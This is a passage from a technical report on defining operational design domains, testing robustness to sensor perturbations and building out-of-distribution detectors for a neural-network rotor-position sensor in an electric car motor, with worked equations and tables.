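| Battery charge from 5% to 100% | Supply voltage from 300 to 420 V | Voltage vector up to 173 V long at the lowest supply voltage and 242 V at the highest | Supply voltage at the inverter |
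| Fifteen years of use | Current sensors within their calibration limits | Current noise with a standard deviation up to 1 A†, offset up to 3 A | Sensor readings while no current flows, sum of the three phase currents |
| Fifteen years of use | Inverter and any voltage sensors within their specifications | Voltage noise with a standard deviation up to 1 V†, offset up to 2 V | Difference between commanded and measured phase voltages |

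The first row shows how a speed limit for the car becomes a timing limit for the inputs. At 160 km/h the motor turns at about 13,300 rpm, which with four pole pairs gives roughly 880 magnetic cycles a second. The rotor then moves 32° electrical between two passes of the control loop. An unexpected delay of 9 µs in all four inputs produces an error of 3° electrical (own calculation). A real design would need a much tighter limit, because a 9 µs delay uses up the whole target tolerance.

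A limit is useful at runtime only if the car can measure the relevant quantity. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The ODD included clear daylight and good weather, but the images came without weather or lighting records, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and orientation.

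Leaving out the shaft sensor creates a similar problem for the motor. The controller normally calculates the motor's speed from successive position estimates, so it cannot use that speed to check independently whether the network is within its speed limits. The wheel-speed sensors provide an independent value. The controller's torque reading also depends on the estimated angle, but the length of the current vector, $\sqrt{i_\alpha^2+i_\beta^2}$, does not.

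Some entries are difficult to monitor. The sum of the phase currents can reveal an offset only if the inverter measures all three phases, and many inverters measure two and calculate the third. The voltage comparison needs voltage sensors, which a design may lack if it uses the commanded voltages. A designer who cannot check a limit with the available measurements has to add a sensor or show by other means that the limit will hold.

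### Testing whether the levels agree

Once the limits exist at each level, engineers have to test whether they fit together. Let $C$ be the set of conditions that the vehicle's ODD allows. Let $g(c)$ be the set of all input signals that can occur in condition $c$, including noise and sensor errors. Let $X$ be the set of inputs for which the developers require the network to stay within its tolerance. The refinement is consistent if

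$$g(c) \subseteq X \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

Every condition allowed for the vehicle must lead only to inputs allowed for the network, except when the network does not supply the angle. For example, the car in the table can start from rest, but the network has a minimum speed. Engineers have to list each exception with the estimator that covers it, or there could be conditions that neither the network nor an estimator covers.

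*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a framework for farm machinery that tests the opposite direction. In this framework, a machine process belongs to the ODD only if it satisfies all the constraints from the levels above. This rule keeps forbidden conditions out of the lower levels, but it would not reveal that a lower level had omitted a permitted condition. For example, in a car approved for −30 to 45 °C, a network restricted to 20 °C would pass the agricultural rule but fail the test above.

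Testers cannot check infinitely many conditions one by one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) mentions the classification tree method, which is common in the car industry and helps testers cover the inputs as fully as possible. According to the paper, tree-like structures are too limited for a complex ODD, and it describes formal models that also capture how the properties of a situation depend on each other.

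The motor's inputs are much easier to cover than a camera's. Hawkins lists six features for the road-sign detector, such as rain, fog and glare, each with three or four levels. These levels form 1,728 combinations (own count), and each level still covers countless different images. For the motor, ten values each of speed, torque, winding temperature and supply voltage give 10,000 combinations, all of which can be simulated. A few numbers describe each combination almost completely.

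Every point on such a grid is a steady state, so the grid leaves out transitions between points, such as hard acceleration, a sudden loss of wheel grip or a sudden change in supply voltage. Engineers have to add these separately, with limits on how fast each quantity may change.

### A permitted temperature that the training data omit

The winding temperature shows how the test can fail. Copper's resistance rises with temperature as

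$$R(T) = R_{20}\,\bigl[1 + 0.00393\,(T - 20)\bigr]$$

where $T$ is in degrees Celsius and $R_{20}$ is the resistance at 20 °C. Suppose that the developers recorded all their training data in short runs on a test bench, with the windings at about 25 °C. The ODD of the invented car allows 150 °C. At that temperature the resistance is 15.1 milliohms instead of 10.2, an increase of 48%.

To see the effect, imagine an estimator that solves the motor equations with the resistance of the cool winding. It subtracts too little resistive voltage and attributes the remainder to the back-EMF. The resulting angle error $\varepsilon$ follows from

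$$\tan\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta R\,|i_d|}{\omega\psi + \Delta R\,i_q}$$

where $\Delta R$ is the increase in resistance. If all the current flows at right angles to the magnets, $i_d$ is zero and the hotter winding causes no angle error. Many motors with buried magnets, however, use a negative $i_d$ even at low speed. With $i_d$ at −350 A, $i_q$ at 350 A and a speed of 1000 rpm, the error is about 3.2°, just outside the target tolerance. At 5000 rpm it falls to about 0.7° (own calculations).

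These figures only indicate the rough size of the problem. The formula assumes the same inductance in every direction. In a motor with buried magnets, the difference in inductance usually strengthens the position signal and reduces the error, but heat weakens the magnets, which increases the error. A network may also do better or worse than the equations, because nobody knows exactly which relationship it has learned from the cool motor.

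The dangerous combination is a hot winding, high torque and low speed, as on a slow climb up a mountain pass with a trailer. All four inputs can stay within their normal ranges during such a climb. Each current and voltage could have occurred on the test bench, but not in that combination at that rotor angle. A range check on the individual inputs would therefore miss the problem, whereas a temperature sensor in the winding would detect it directly.

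The developers can record data from hot motors and retrain the network, or give it the winding temperature as a fifth input. The carmaker can instead lower the permitted temperature, but drivers would then lose power on long climbs. Raising the speed at which the network takes over would also reduce the error, provided the low-speed estimator can cover the additional range. The last two options change higher-level requirements, so the developers cannot choose them on their own.

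### Why a box of limits differs from the training data

Separate minimum and maximum values describe a box with one dimension for each quantity, but real operating points do not fill it. Suppose the invented motor can deliver at most 150 kW. It can then produce its full torque of 210 newton-metres only up to about 6800 rpm, and about half that torque at 13,300 rpm. Between 1000 rpm and top speed, about 16% of the rectangle formed by the speed limits and positive torque limits requires more power than the motor can deliver (own calculation).

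The mismatch is larger for the network's inputs. A current vector of limited length stays inside a circle, while separate limits on $i_\alpha$ and $i_\beta$ describe the square around that circle. The same applies to the voltages. Together, the two circular limits allow only 62% of the four-dimensional box defined by the separate limits. Real signals occupy a still smaller region. At a fixed temperature and supply voltage, if the controller chooses its currents by a fixed rule, only speed, torque and rotor angle can vary in steady operation. These three determine all four inputs, so the training data lie close to a three-dimensional surface within the box.

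A motor can therefore leave the training data while every signal stays within its limits. Heating a winding slightly changes the relationship between the signals, and a sensor offset shifts the measured signals away from that relationship. An ODD monitor checks limits that engineers have written down, whereas an OOD detector has to learn how the training data are distributed, including how the signals depend on each other. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes a similar distinction and holds the system's architecture responsible for ensuring that a learned component receives only inputs that fit both its defined input space and its intended function.

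Training data can also lie outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues compared the runway images in a public dataset with the specified range of landing approaches and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (about 64%) were inside it. They removed the rest before training. An OOD detector trained on the full set would have learned to accept some approaches that the ODD excludes.

For a motor, removing such data could make the network less reliable near the 150 °C limit, where a temperature sensor may read a few degrees too low. If developers keep recordings from slightly above the limit, they need a separate ODD monitor to enforce the limit, because the OOD detector will classify data from the hotter motor as in-distribution.

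Dario and colleagues add the model scope, the set of inputs for which the network's output is correct. This set matters most for safety, but nobody can fully determine it, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input. They represent the model scope as only partly overlapping with the training distribution.

The two kinds of monitor also need different measurements. To test their detectors, Dario and colleagues added blur, fog and noise to the images but left the aircraft's recorded position unchanged. An ODD monitor that checks position cannot detect these changes. Similarly, a drifting current sensor in a car leaves the wheel speeds, winding temperature and supply voltage normal, so only a monitor that examines the currents can detect the drift.

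### Expert-written and data-derived domains

Experts normally write the ODD early in development, before much data exists. They know the limits of the battery and the motor, but may overlook how conditions combine. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving the ODD from data recorded during operation instead.

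Their method starts with a set of recorded operating conditions, such as combinations of speed and altitude, and removes near-duplicates. Each remaining record becomes an anchor point $x_i$ with a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i(x)$, which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines these values into one score for any new condition $x$:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

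If two anchors give a condition values of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the combined score is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Conditions near many anchors score close to 1. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold with separate recordings so that the ODD wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of similar data. Engineers can also supply forbidden conditions, and the method then narrows the nearby bell curves until each forbidden condition scores below a fixed limit.

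Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental systems that help aircraft avoid collisions, one by vertical and one by horizontal manoeuvres. Each system's true ODD was already known, so they could compare it with the ODD that the method derived from recorded states (622,110 for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one). They used one million test conditions for each system. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted belonged to the true ODD, compared with 79% and 74% if it had accepted every condition.

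The method was much less successful at finding all the permitted conditions. With a 10% allowance for wrongly excluded data, it recognised only 59% of the permitted test conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The allowance applies to conditions like those in the recordings, which did not reach large parts of the true ODD. A monitor built this way would rarely approve a forbidden condition, but it could raise many alarms in permitted ones.

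Christensen and colleagues also compared their method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data. When they excluded a region from the vertical system's ODD, the hull accepted 55% of the test points from that region. Their method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was given examples of the forbidden conditions. Like the box of limits, a hull can include areas that contain no data.

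The results depend on having enough data. In an artificial test with five quantities and sparse recordings, the derived region overlapped with the true one by at most 3% under the default rule for the width of the bell curves, and by up to 59% with a different setting (both at a fixed score threshold of 0.5). This sensitivity would matter for a motor described by five quantities, such as speed, torque, winding temperature, supply voltage and sensor age.

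Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more fundamental limitation, which is that their ODD shows where data are dense, and dense data do not make a condition safe. If a fleet often drives with a dangerous sensor fault, the fault becomes part of the derived ODD, while a permitted but rare mountain climb may be missing. They also did not test how the method performs when operation differs from the recordings or when the data are mislabelled. They present the method as a supplement to expert knowledge.

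For the motor, the two approaches work best together. Experts can set the temperature and torque limits from the hardware and the safety goals. A region derived from the training data can then show which permitted combinations have no recordings, such as a hot winding at low speed. Defining the ODD from the training data alone would hide this gap, because the missing condition would fall outside the ODD even though drivers would still encounter it.

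### A specification that software can read

Scholz and colleagues recommend a semi-formal, machine-readable ODD organized by parameter or category. They argue that a phrase such as "urban driving" is too vague to act on and that a complete mathematical model is often impractical. A structured list lets engineers trace each limit through the levels and compare it automatically with the training data.

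Shakeri shows what the basic entries could look like. Each statement has the form $A \bowtie d$, where $A$ is an attribute, $d$ a value and $\bowtie$ a comparison such as = or ≤. For the invented motor, an engineer could write:

$$T_{\text{winding}} \le 150\ ^\circ\text{C}, \qquad n \ge 1000\ \text{rpm}, \qquad V_{\text{supply}} \ge 300\ \text{V}$$

A program can evaluate each statement as true or false at a given moment, so the same list can serve as both a test plan and the basis of a runtime monitor. The standards body ASAM is developing OpenODD, a common language for exchanging such specifications more widely.

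Statements that compare one attribute with a fixed value cannot directly describe a torque limit that falls with speed. An engineer can express this limit by adding power as an attribute and limiting it to 150 kW. According to Christensen and colleagues, an ODD needs both a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters depend on each other. A spreadsheet of minimum and maximum values provides only the taxonomy.

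Besides a limit, each entry should identify the higher-level condition behind it, the sensor that measures it and the recordings that cover it, to support the consistency test. It should also state the unit and reference frame, because software would accept an electrical angle in place of a mechanical one without raising an error.

### What the supplier must tell the carmaker

A chip maker or motor supplier may develop the AI position sensor before it knows which car will use it. ISO 26262 allows this for a safety element out of context (SEooC), a component developed from assumptions about its future surroundings. Scholz and colleagues propose the same approach for learned components. The supplier has to state the expected input distribution, the ODD boundaries and the expected performance, and provide interfaces that reveal violations of these assumptions while the car runs. The carmaker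 has to check the assumptions during integration.

For the motor, the list should begin with its type, number of pole pairs and the variation between individual units. A network trained on one motor cannot learn how much others from the same production line differ from it. The supplier should also give the ranges and combinations of speed, torque, winding temperature and supply voltage in the training data, and how fast each quantity changed. The carmaker can compare these with recordings from its own vehicle before anyone drives it on a public road.

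The description of the inputs has to be equally exact. It should specify the sampling rate, delay, scaling and expected sensor errors. It also has to state whether the voltages are measured or commanded, a point on which the white paper gives two accounts. If a supplier trained the network on measured voltages and a carmaker connected it to commanded ones, the values would look normal but contain the inverter's errors, and the network would operate outside its training data from the first day.

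The performance statement needs the target tolerance, the share of samples that meet it and the longest time an error may persist. The supplier should also state which conditions the network does not cover, such as standstill.

Some assumptions can fail years after a successful integration. Skoglund and colleagues point out that training data represent only the conditions in which they were collected, and call for monitoring in service to check that those conditions still apply. The supplier of a position sensor could, for example, provide the sensor's OOD score and specify the value at which the supplier's performance claim no longer holds. The carmaker still has to decide what the car should do when the score crosses that limit, because the supplier does not know the vehicle's hazards.

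## Testing which input errors the network tolerates

Before engineers design a monitor, they need to know which input errors the network can tolerate. They add deliberate errors of known size, called perturbations, to the network's inputs and measure how much less accurate the estimated angle becomes. If a small offset pushes the angle outside the tolerance, a monitor has to catch that offset. But an alarm for a current sensor that reads 2% too high would interrupt normal driving for no benefit if the network still returns a good angle.

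### Four domains

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a group mainly from the aircraft, rail and car industries, divides the situations that a learned component can encounter into four domains. Scholz and colleagues adapt this scheme for their motor controller.

A current sensor that slowly drifts could pass through all four domains. In the nominal domain, the sensor is accurate and the motor runs under the conditions the developers designed the network for. In the robustness domain, the sensor has a small offset, but the estimated angle stays within tolerance. In the resilience domain, the angle is wrong, but a monitor raises an alarm and a fallback takes over. In the failure domain, the monitor fails to detect the error or the fallback starts too late, and the motor delivers the wrong torque.

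A smaller disturbance can be more dangerous than a larger one, although the order of the domains suggests otherwise. A current reading that drops to zero is a large error, but it is easy to detect and can stay in the resilience domain. A modest offset can lead to the failure domain because the signal still looks normal.

The robustness domain is also a requirement that the network may not meet. Developers choose the range of errors that the network must tolerate and then test whether it does. If the network fails to tolerate some of these errors, a monitor has to cover them, even though the scheme assigns them to the network.

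### What counts as robust

Scholz and colleagues define robustness as

$$\Pr\bigl(d_T(T,\;T_{do(M)=m}) \le \alpha_T\bigr) \ge p \quad \text{for every } m \in D_M$$

Here $M$ stands for the network's inputs, $m$ for a perturbation and $D_M$ for the robustness domain. The network's output is $T$ on the original inputs and $T_{do(M)=m}$ on the perturbed ones, and $d_T$ is the difference between the two. The target tolerance $\alpha_T$ is 3°, which the developers derived from simulated speed errors, and $p$ is 0.95. So for every perturbation in the domain, the output must stay within 3° of its unperturbed value with a probability of at least 0.95.

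The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and marks a deliberate change rather than an observed one. In ordinary recordings, noisy currents might occur mostly at high load, so one couldn't tell whether the noise or the load caused a poor estimate. Adding noise to otherwise unchanged samples separates their effects.

The definition compares the network's output under perturbation with its undisturbed output, not with the rotor's actual position. A network that was always 10° off would count as perfectly robust if perturbations never changed its output. The published results avoid this problem by counting the samples with a position error below 3°. This measure is more useful, but in many cases also stricter. If the undisturbed estimate is already 2° off and a perturbation adds another 2° in the same direction, the sample meets the definition but fails the test because its total error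 is 4°. Converting the network for the microcontroller adds further error that counts toward the 3° limit.

Scholz and colleagues assume the value of 0.95 and do not derive it from a safety goal. In an hour of driving, the remaining 5% amounts to three minutes. Single bad estimates scattered over the hour would probably do no harm, but the definition also allows the same number to fall within one long climb.

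### Seven simulated input errors

The table lists the seven perturbations, with a likely physical cause for each in the last column. The causes are partly based on Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), who tested learned sensors against a similar set of faults in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*.

| Perturbation | Range | What the test does | Likely physical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.95 to 1.05 | Multiplies the input by a constant | Sensor whose sensitivity has changed with heat or age |
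| Bias | −0.667 to 0.667 | Adds a constant | Poor zero calibration, slow drift |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 0 to 0.0133 | Adds random scatter | Electrical interference |
| Series shift | 0 to 8 time steps | Shifts the currents or voltages in time | Late conversion or transmission |
| Short | −0.1 to 0.1 | Adds a value | Brief spike, for example from switching |
| Omission | 1 to 4 time steps, on 1% of the data | Sets the input to zero | Lost samples, loose contact |
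| Constant fault | 1 to 8 time steps, on 1% of the data | Holds the input at one value | Frozen converter, signal that stops updating |

Scholz and colleagues took the ranges for gain, bias and noise from typical current-sensor specifications, citing an Infineon sensor for industrial applications. They assumed plausible values for the other four perturbations. They applied the perturbations to the voltages as well as the currents, although a current sensor's data sheet does not cover errors in a commanded voltage.

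The ranges for bias, noise and short have no units, but the Clarke transform suggests that the bias range may be in amperes. If the sensor in phase $a$ reads 1 ampere too high and the other two are correct, $i_\alpha$ rises by 0.667 amperes, which numerically matches the bias limit (own calculation). An equal offset in all three sensors would cancel out, so a useful test has to include unequal offsets.

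A short perturbation has the same instruction as a bias, "Add m to input". Its name suggests a brief spike, and the later chapter on detectors confirms that short perturbations affected only about 1% of the test data. Their limit is also less than a sixth of the bias limit. The network may therefore have done better on short perturbations because the test was milder.

All seven perturbations imitate errors in the signals or their timing, not changes in the motor itself, so a network could pass every test and still fail when the motor's winding is hot. Scholz and colleagues also report no results for combined perturbations. An ageing sensor may have an offset, a wrong gain and more noise at once, and together these errors must stay within a single 3° allowance.

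### What the network tolerated

More than 95% of the estimates stayed within 3° under gain, Gaussian noise, short perturbations, omissions and constant faults. Scholz and colleagues conclude that the network is robust against these five errors. They write that bias "may impact model performance", and later add that either bias or series shift can degrade the estimate even inside the required range.

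The results for gain and noise are the most convincing because these perturbations normally affect every sample. The motor equations also make the gain result plausible. If all four inputs are 5% too high, the calculated back-EMF is also 5% too high, but the angle depends only on its direction, which doesn't change. Even if $v_\beta$ alone is 5% too high, the angle shifts by at most 1.4° when the back-EMF makes up nearly all of the voltage (own calculation).

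A bias does change the direction. The back-EMF rotates while the offset stays fixed, so the angle error swings from positive to negative and back in every magnetic cycle, and the torque can pulsate with it. The size of the error depends heavily on which input has the offset. The invented car from the previous section has a winding resistance of 10 milliohms and a back-EMF of 29 volts at 1000 rpm. An estimator that solves the motor equations multiplies a current offset of 3 amperes by the resistance, so the voltage error is only 0.03 volts and the angle shifts by less than 0.1°. A voltage offset of 2 volts shifts the angle by up to 3.9° (own calculations). The engineers would thus have to tighten the illustrative limit of 2 volts in that car's ODD, because it would be too loose at low speed.

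A network may respond to an offset differently from the equations, particularly if its training data included no offsets. Developers should therefore test each input separately, because a single result for "bias" does not show whether the monitor should check the current sensors or the voltages.

### Why one late sample can exceed the tolerance

Scholz and colleagues note that the delays they tested for series shift exceed those usually found in real systems. At 6000 rpm and an assumed sampling rate of 10 kHz, the shaft turns 3.6° per sample. If all four inputs arrive even one sample late, an otherwise perfect network returns the angle from one sample earlier and misses the 3° tolerance. With a delay of eight samples, the error is 28.8°.

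These are shaft angles. With four pole pairs, each sample of delay would add 14.4° of electrical angle error, and from the seventh sample onwards the error would exceed 90° and reverse the torque (own calculations).

More training data would not solve the problem, because at steady speed late inputs are identical to on-time inputs from a moment earlier. Conventional software can correct a known, constant delay by adding the angle the rotor turns in that time. Detecting an unexpected delay requires checking the samples' time stamps.

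The test may instead have delayed the currents relative to the voltages, or the reverse. The signals would then no longer be consistent with each other, which would explain why three of the four OOD detectors flagged most of the heavily shifted samples. Late voltages would still cause an error close to the one calculated here at high speed, while late currents would usually cause a smaller error.

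### What a 95% pass mark can hide

Omissions and constant faults touched only about 1% of the data, but the pass mark applies to all of it. Let $q$ be the share of estimates that a fault affects, $s_{\text{clean}}$ the share of unaffected estimates within the tolerance, and $s_{\text{fault}}$ the same share among the affected ones. The overall result is

$$S = (1-q)\,s_{\text{clean}} + q\,s_{\text{fault}}$$

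Suppose that 97% of the unaffected estimates are good and every affected estimate is bad. With $q$ at 1%, $0.99 \times 0.97 = 96.0\%$ of all estimates are good, and the network passes, even if every affected estimate points in the opposite direction to the rotor.

A simple network will probably fail on nearly all of these samples. If it uses only the current sample and all four inputs drop to zero, it returns the same angle wherever the rotor is. That angle is within ±3° of the rotor's position for 6° out of 360°, or 1.7% of the time. If all four inputs freeze while the rotor turns at 6000 rpm, the rotor is 3.6° ahead after one sample, which is already outside ±3° (own calculations, again assuming 10 kHz).

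The criticism is weaker for a network that also uses past samples. With the ten-sample window of the MathWorks example, a single zero stays in the window for ten estimates. Isolated zeros in 1% of the samples could therefore affect up to 10% of the estimates, and a network that failed on all of those would miss the pass mark. Constant faults of eight samples would affect only about 2% of the estimates, so the network could fail on all of those and still pass. Scholz and colleagues do not state how many past samples their network uses.

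The result for short perturbations has the same weakness, so three of the five passes give little information about how the network behaves during a fault. The overall figure is still relevant to how often the motor would run with a bad angle if such faults affected 1% of samples, but a monitor's designer needs to know what happens once a fault has begun.

### Measuring the fault itself

A better test would report the error for only the affected estimates, separately for each speed and load. It would include the estimates just after the fault, while old values remain in the network's window. It would also record the longest continuous period in which the error exceeds the tolerance, which engineers can compare with the fault-tolerant time interval.

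Brandt and colleagues show how much an average can conceal. They applied ten sensor faults at 20 levels of severity, one sensor at a time, to models that estimate quantities such as battery charge and tyre temperature. Besides average errors, they recorded the lowest severity at which any fault in any sensor made a model no better than always guessing the average value from its training data. One tyre-temperature model, built from decision trees, had an average error only 19% higher with faults than without. Yet at the lowest severity, at least one fault had already made it no better than the guess. (Even that level includes a completely frozen sensor, so a tiny offset need not have been responsible.)

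None of their nine datasets concerns rotor position, but the measure is easy to apply to the motor. Engineers would look for the smallest perturbation that pushes the angle outside the tolerance for too long at any permitted speed and load.

The test also has to run in closed loop, because altered recordings leave out how the network's errors affect its next inputs. At low speed, for example, the current controllers have time to drive the measured currents to their targets, so a current offset can disappear from the measurements while remaining in the real currents. A network tested on recordings with an added offset would then receive different inputs than it would in the car.

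Engineers can run such tests on a bench before anyone drives the car. Gecic and Garcia's demonstration connects a hysteresis brake to the motor to produce a wide range of operating conditions for training, verification and control on real hardware. They also estimate how sensitive the network's predictions are to changes in its inputs.

### Making the network less sensitive to an offset

Scholz and colleagues suggest four remedies for bias. The most direct is to add offsets to the training data but keep the correct angles, so that the network learns to give the right answer despite the offsets. Adversarial training uses the worst offsets in the expected range. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. Regularisation restricts training so that the network relies less on fine details of its data.

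Similar ideas have been used on car data for years. *Building robust prediction models for defective sensor data using Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) describes work at Bosch that added synthetic noise to the training data and randomly switched off parts of the network during training, so that predictions would not depend on a few signals. Bosch's datasets often contain several hundred measurements and calculated values per vehicle, whereas the position estimator has four signals. If $v_\alpha$ fails, the estimator loses the input that carries most of the information about the sine.

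Averaging several networks reduces random differences between them, but if none has learned to handle an offset, they may all err in the same direction. Delseny and colleagues list separate sensor chains as one way to make redundant networks differ, but extra sensors would cancel part of the saving that motivated the design.

Brandt and colleagues measured the drawbacks of more robust training. They used a transformer, a network that compares all the time steps in its input with each other, and trained it in the standard way and with three protective methods. We calculated the last two columns from their averages across the nine datasets.

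| Training method | Error with faults divided by error without | Change in error with faults | Change in error without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.72 | Reference | Reference |
| Adversarial training | 1.25 | −3% | +33% |
| Randomly removing whole sensors | 1.48 | +10% | +27% |
| Pretraining on simulated sensor faults | 1.27 | −11% | +20% |

Adversarial training has the best result in the first column of numbers mainly because it made the model worse on good data. Its average error with faults hardly fell. Pretraining on simulated faults reduced that error more and also had the smallest relative degradation under bias and drift, although some of the same researchers developed that method. For the motor, a 20% larger error in normal operation could use up much of the 3° allowance, so developers have to repeat the test on undisturbed data after applying each remedy.

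Randomly removing sensors led to the highest average error with faults, but the error rose by only 3.4% when a reliable detector identified the faulty sensor and software replaced its signal with the average from the training data. A less robust network can therefore be acceptable if a monitor can identify the bad input.

For the AI position sensor, Scholz and colleagues leave any remaining bias to runtime monitoring and fault isolation. The monitors also have to cover unexpected delays and longer interruptions. At 10 kHz, the longest omission in the required range lasts 0.4 ms and the longest constant fault lasts 0.8 ms, but the fault from a broken sensor wire can last until someone repairs the car.

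## Building monitors for the neural network

A component-level monitor can use the four input signals, the two outputs and, if the developers provide one, an estimate of each output's reliability. Most published work on this motor concerns the inputs. Scholz and colleagues tested four out-of-distribution detectors, and Gecic and Garcia's demonstration includes a "distribution discriminator" that classifies a rotor-position network's data as in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

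### Four ways to score an input

Each of the four detectors computes a single number, the score, from the network's inputs and compares it with a threshold. A higher score means a more unusual input. In the formulas below, $x$ is the list of $k$ input values.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a sample lies from the average of the training data, relative to how widely the data spread in that direction:

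$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

To train the monitor, developers calculate the mean $\mu$ of every input and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each input varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The car's controller stores only $\mu$ and the inverse of $\Sigma$.

The white paper describes diagonal distance less clearly. It calls the method a lightweight variant, but also says that it rests on a "use-case specific correlation of voltage and currents", and refers to a 2025 conference paper by Bhattacharjee and colleagues for details. The usual meaning of the name is a Mahalanobis distance that keeps only the diagonal of $\Sigma$, the variances $\sigma_i^2$ of the individual inputs:

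$$D_{\text{diag}}^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

This version ignores correlations, even though the description explicitly mentions them. The name could instead refer to the distance from a diagonal line in a plot of voltage against current.

Kernel density estimation (KDE) places a small bell curve on each of $N$ stored training samples $x_j$ and adds the curves up:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N\,(2\pi h^2)^{k/2}}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

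The score is $-\ln\hat{p}(x)$, which is high where few training samples lie nearby. Developers choose the width $h$. If $h$ is too small, almost every new sample looks unusual. If it is too large, the curves extend across real gaps in the data.

The histogram-based outlier score (HBOS) treats each input separately. Developers sort the training values of each input into bins, and $\hat{p}_i(x_i)$ is the height of the bin that contains the new value:

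$$\text{HBOS}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\hat{p}_i(x_i)$$

Empty bins need a small minimum height, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### What the detectors cost

Infineon's *Projekt KI-IoT* (2024), the final report of a publicly funded project that also involved Fraunhofer IKS, describes an AI position sensor that needs 3,976 multiply-accumulate operations per estimate. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. A network with 28 input values (seven samples of four signals), five hidden layers of 28 units and two outputs would fit that count (own inference). The network in the white paper may be a later version.

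The table shows calculations made for this report for a detector that uses only the current sample (4 values) and one that uses a window of seven samples (28 values). They are based on 1,000 stored samples for KDE and 50 bins per input for HBOS.

| Detector | What training produces | Stored numbers (4 / 28 values) | Multiplications per score (4 / 28 values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Means, inverse covariance matrix | 14 / 434 | 20 / 812 |
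| Diagonal distance (variances only) | Means, variances | 8 / 56 | 8 / 56 |
| KDE | Selected samples, width $h$ | 4,000 / 28,000 | 4,000 / 28,000, plus 1,000 exponentials |
| HBOS | Bin limits and heights | About 200 / 1,400 | 4 / 28, plus one table lookup per value |

A Mahalanobis detector for the current sample adds about 0.5% to the network's arithmetic, but one for the whole window adds about 20%. KDE takes as much arithmetic as the network, even with four values and 1,000 stored samples. Developers can reduce the arithmetic by storing fewer, well-chosen samples.

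Scholz and colleagues consider the two distance methods more suitable for deployment, and write that KDE and HBOS need substantial computing power and memory, especially during training. The concern is justified for KDE, but the standard version does its heaviest computation at runtime, because training consists mostly of storing samples and choosing $h$. The concern is hard to follow for HBOS, because building a histogram takes one pass through the data, and the 2012 paper they cite for the method describes it as "fast" in the title. Unless their implementation differs from the standard one, computing power and memory are poor reasons to reject HBOS.

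### A circle of currents

A small example shows what the scores measure. Suppose that the two currents have an amplitude of 1 and trace a circle, so that $i_\alpha = \cos\varphi$ and $i_\beta = \sin\varphi$. Each has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

$$D^2 = 2\,(i_\alpha^2 + i_\beta^2)$$

Every normal sample lies on the circle and scores 2. If both readings are 50% too high, the score rises to $2 \times 1.5^2 = 4.5$, and a threshold of 3 catches the error. If both readings drop to zero, the sample lies at the centre of the circle, which is also the mean of the data, so it scores 0. The detector therefore rates it as more normal than any training sample, although no training sample was near it.

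An offset of 0.3 on $i_\alpha$ moves the whole circle sideways:

$$D^2 = 2\left[(\cos\varphi + 0.3)^2 + \sin^2\varphi\right] = 2.18 + 1.2\cos\varphi$$

The score now varies between 0.98 and 3.38 and exceeds 3 for about 26% of each turn of the current vector. With four pole pairs at 6000 rpm and a 10 kHz sampling rate, one turn lasts 25 samples, so the detector flags six or seven samples in a row and then none for the rest of the turn. An alarm that required ten consecutive flags would never trigger, even though the offset is always present, but one that counted flags over a full turn could detect it (own calculations).

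The diagonal distance, which uses only the variances, gives exactly the same scores here because the two currents are uncorrelated. KDE and HBOS give different scores, as the next table shows, with $h = 0.1$ for KDE.

| Sample $(i_\alpha, i_\beta)$ | Squared Mahalanobis distance | KDE | HBOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any point on the circle | 2 | Normal | Normal |
| Point on the circle, 50% too large | 4.5 | Unusual | Unusual |
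| (0, 0) | 0 | Very unusual | Slightly unusual |
| (0.95, 0.95) | 3.6 | Unusual | Normal |
| Reading frozen at a point on the circle | 2 | Normal | Normal |

KDE handles the empty centre correctly because it has no stored samples there. It can also detect the offset on both sides of the circle. If its threshold tolerates the same distance from the circle as before, it flags about 46% of each turn instead of 26% (own calculation).

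HBOS has trouble with the point (0.95, 0.95), which is 34% too far from the centre. A sine wave spends much of its time near its peaks, so 0.95 is a common value for each current. The two currents never reach it at the same time, but HBOS can't detect this because it uses a separate histogram for each current. With narrow bins, it rates this impossible sample as more normal than about seven out of eight correct ones (own calculation).

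In a real motor, the length of the current vector changes with the torque, so the currents do not stay on one circle. Suppose normal lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance of each current falls to 1/6, and correct samples at full torque score 6, so the threshold must be above 6. A reading that is 50% too high at half torque then scores only 3.4 and passes. KDE also misses it, because the false reading matches a normal current at higher torque. A false reading of zero passes too, because zero is normal when the motor delivers no torque. A detector needs information beyond the two currents to find such errors.

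### Adding voltages and past samples

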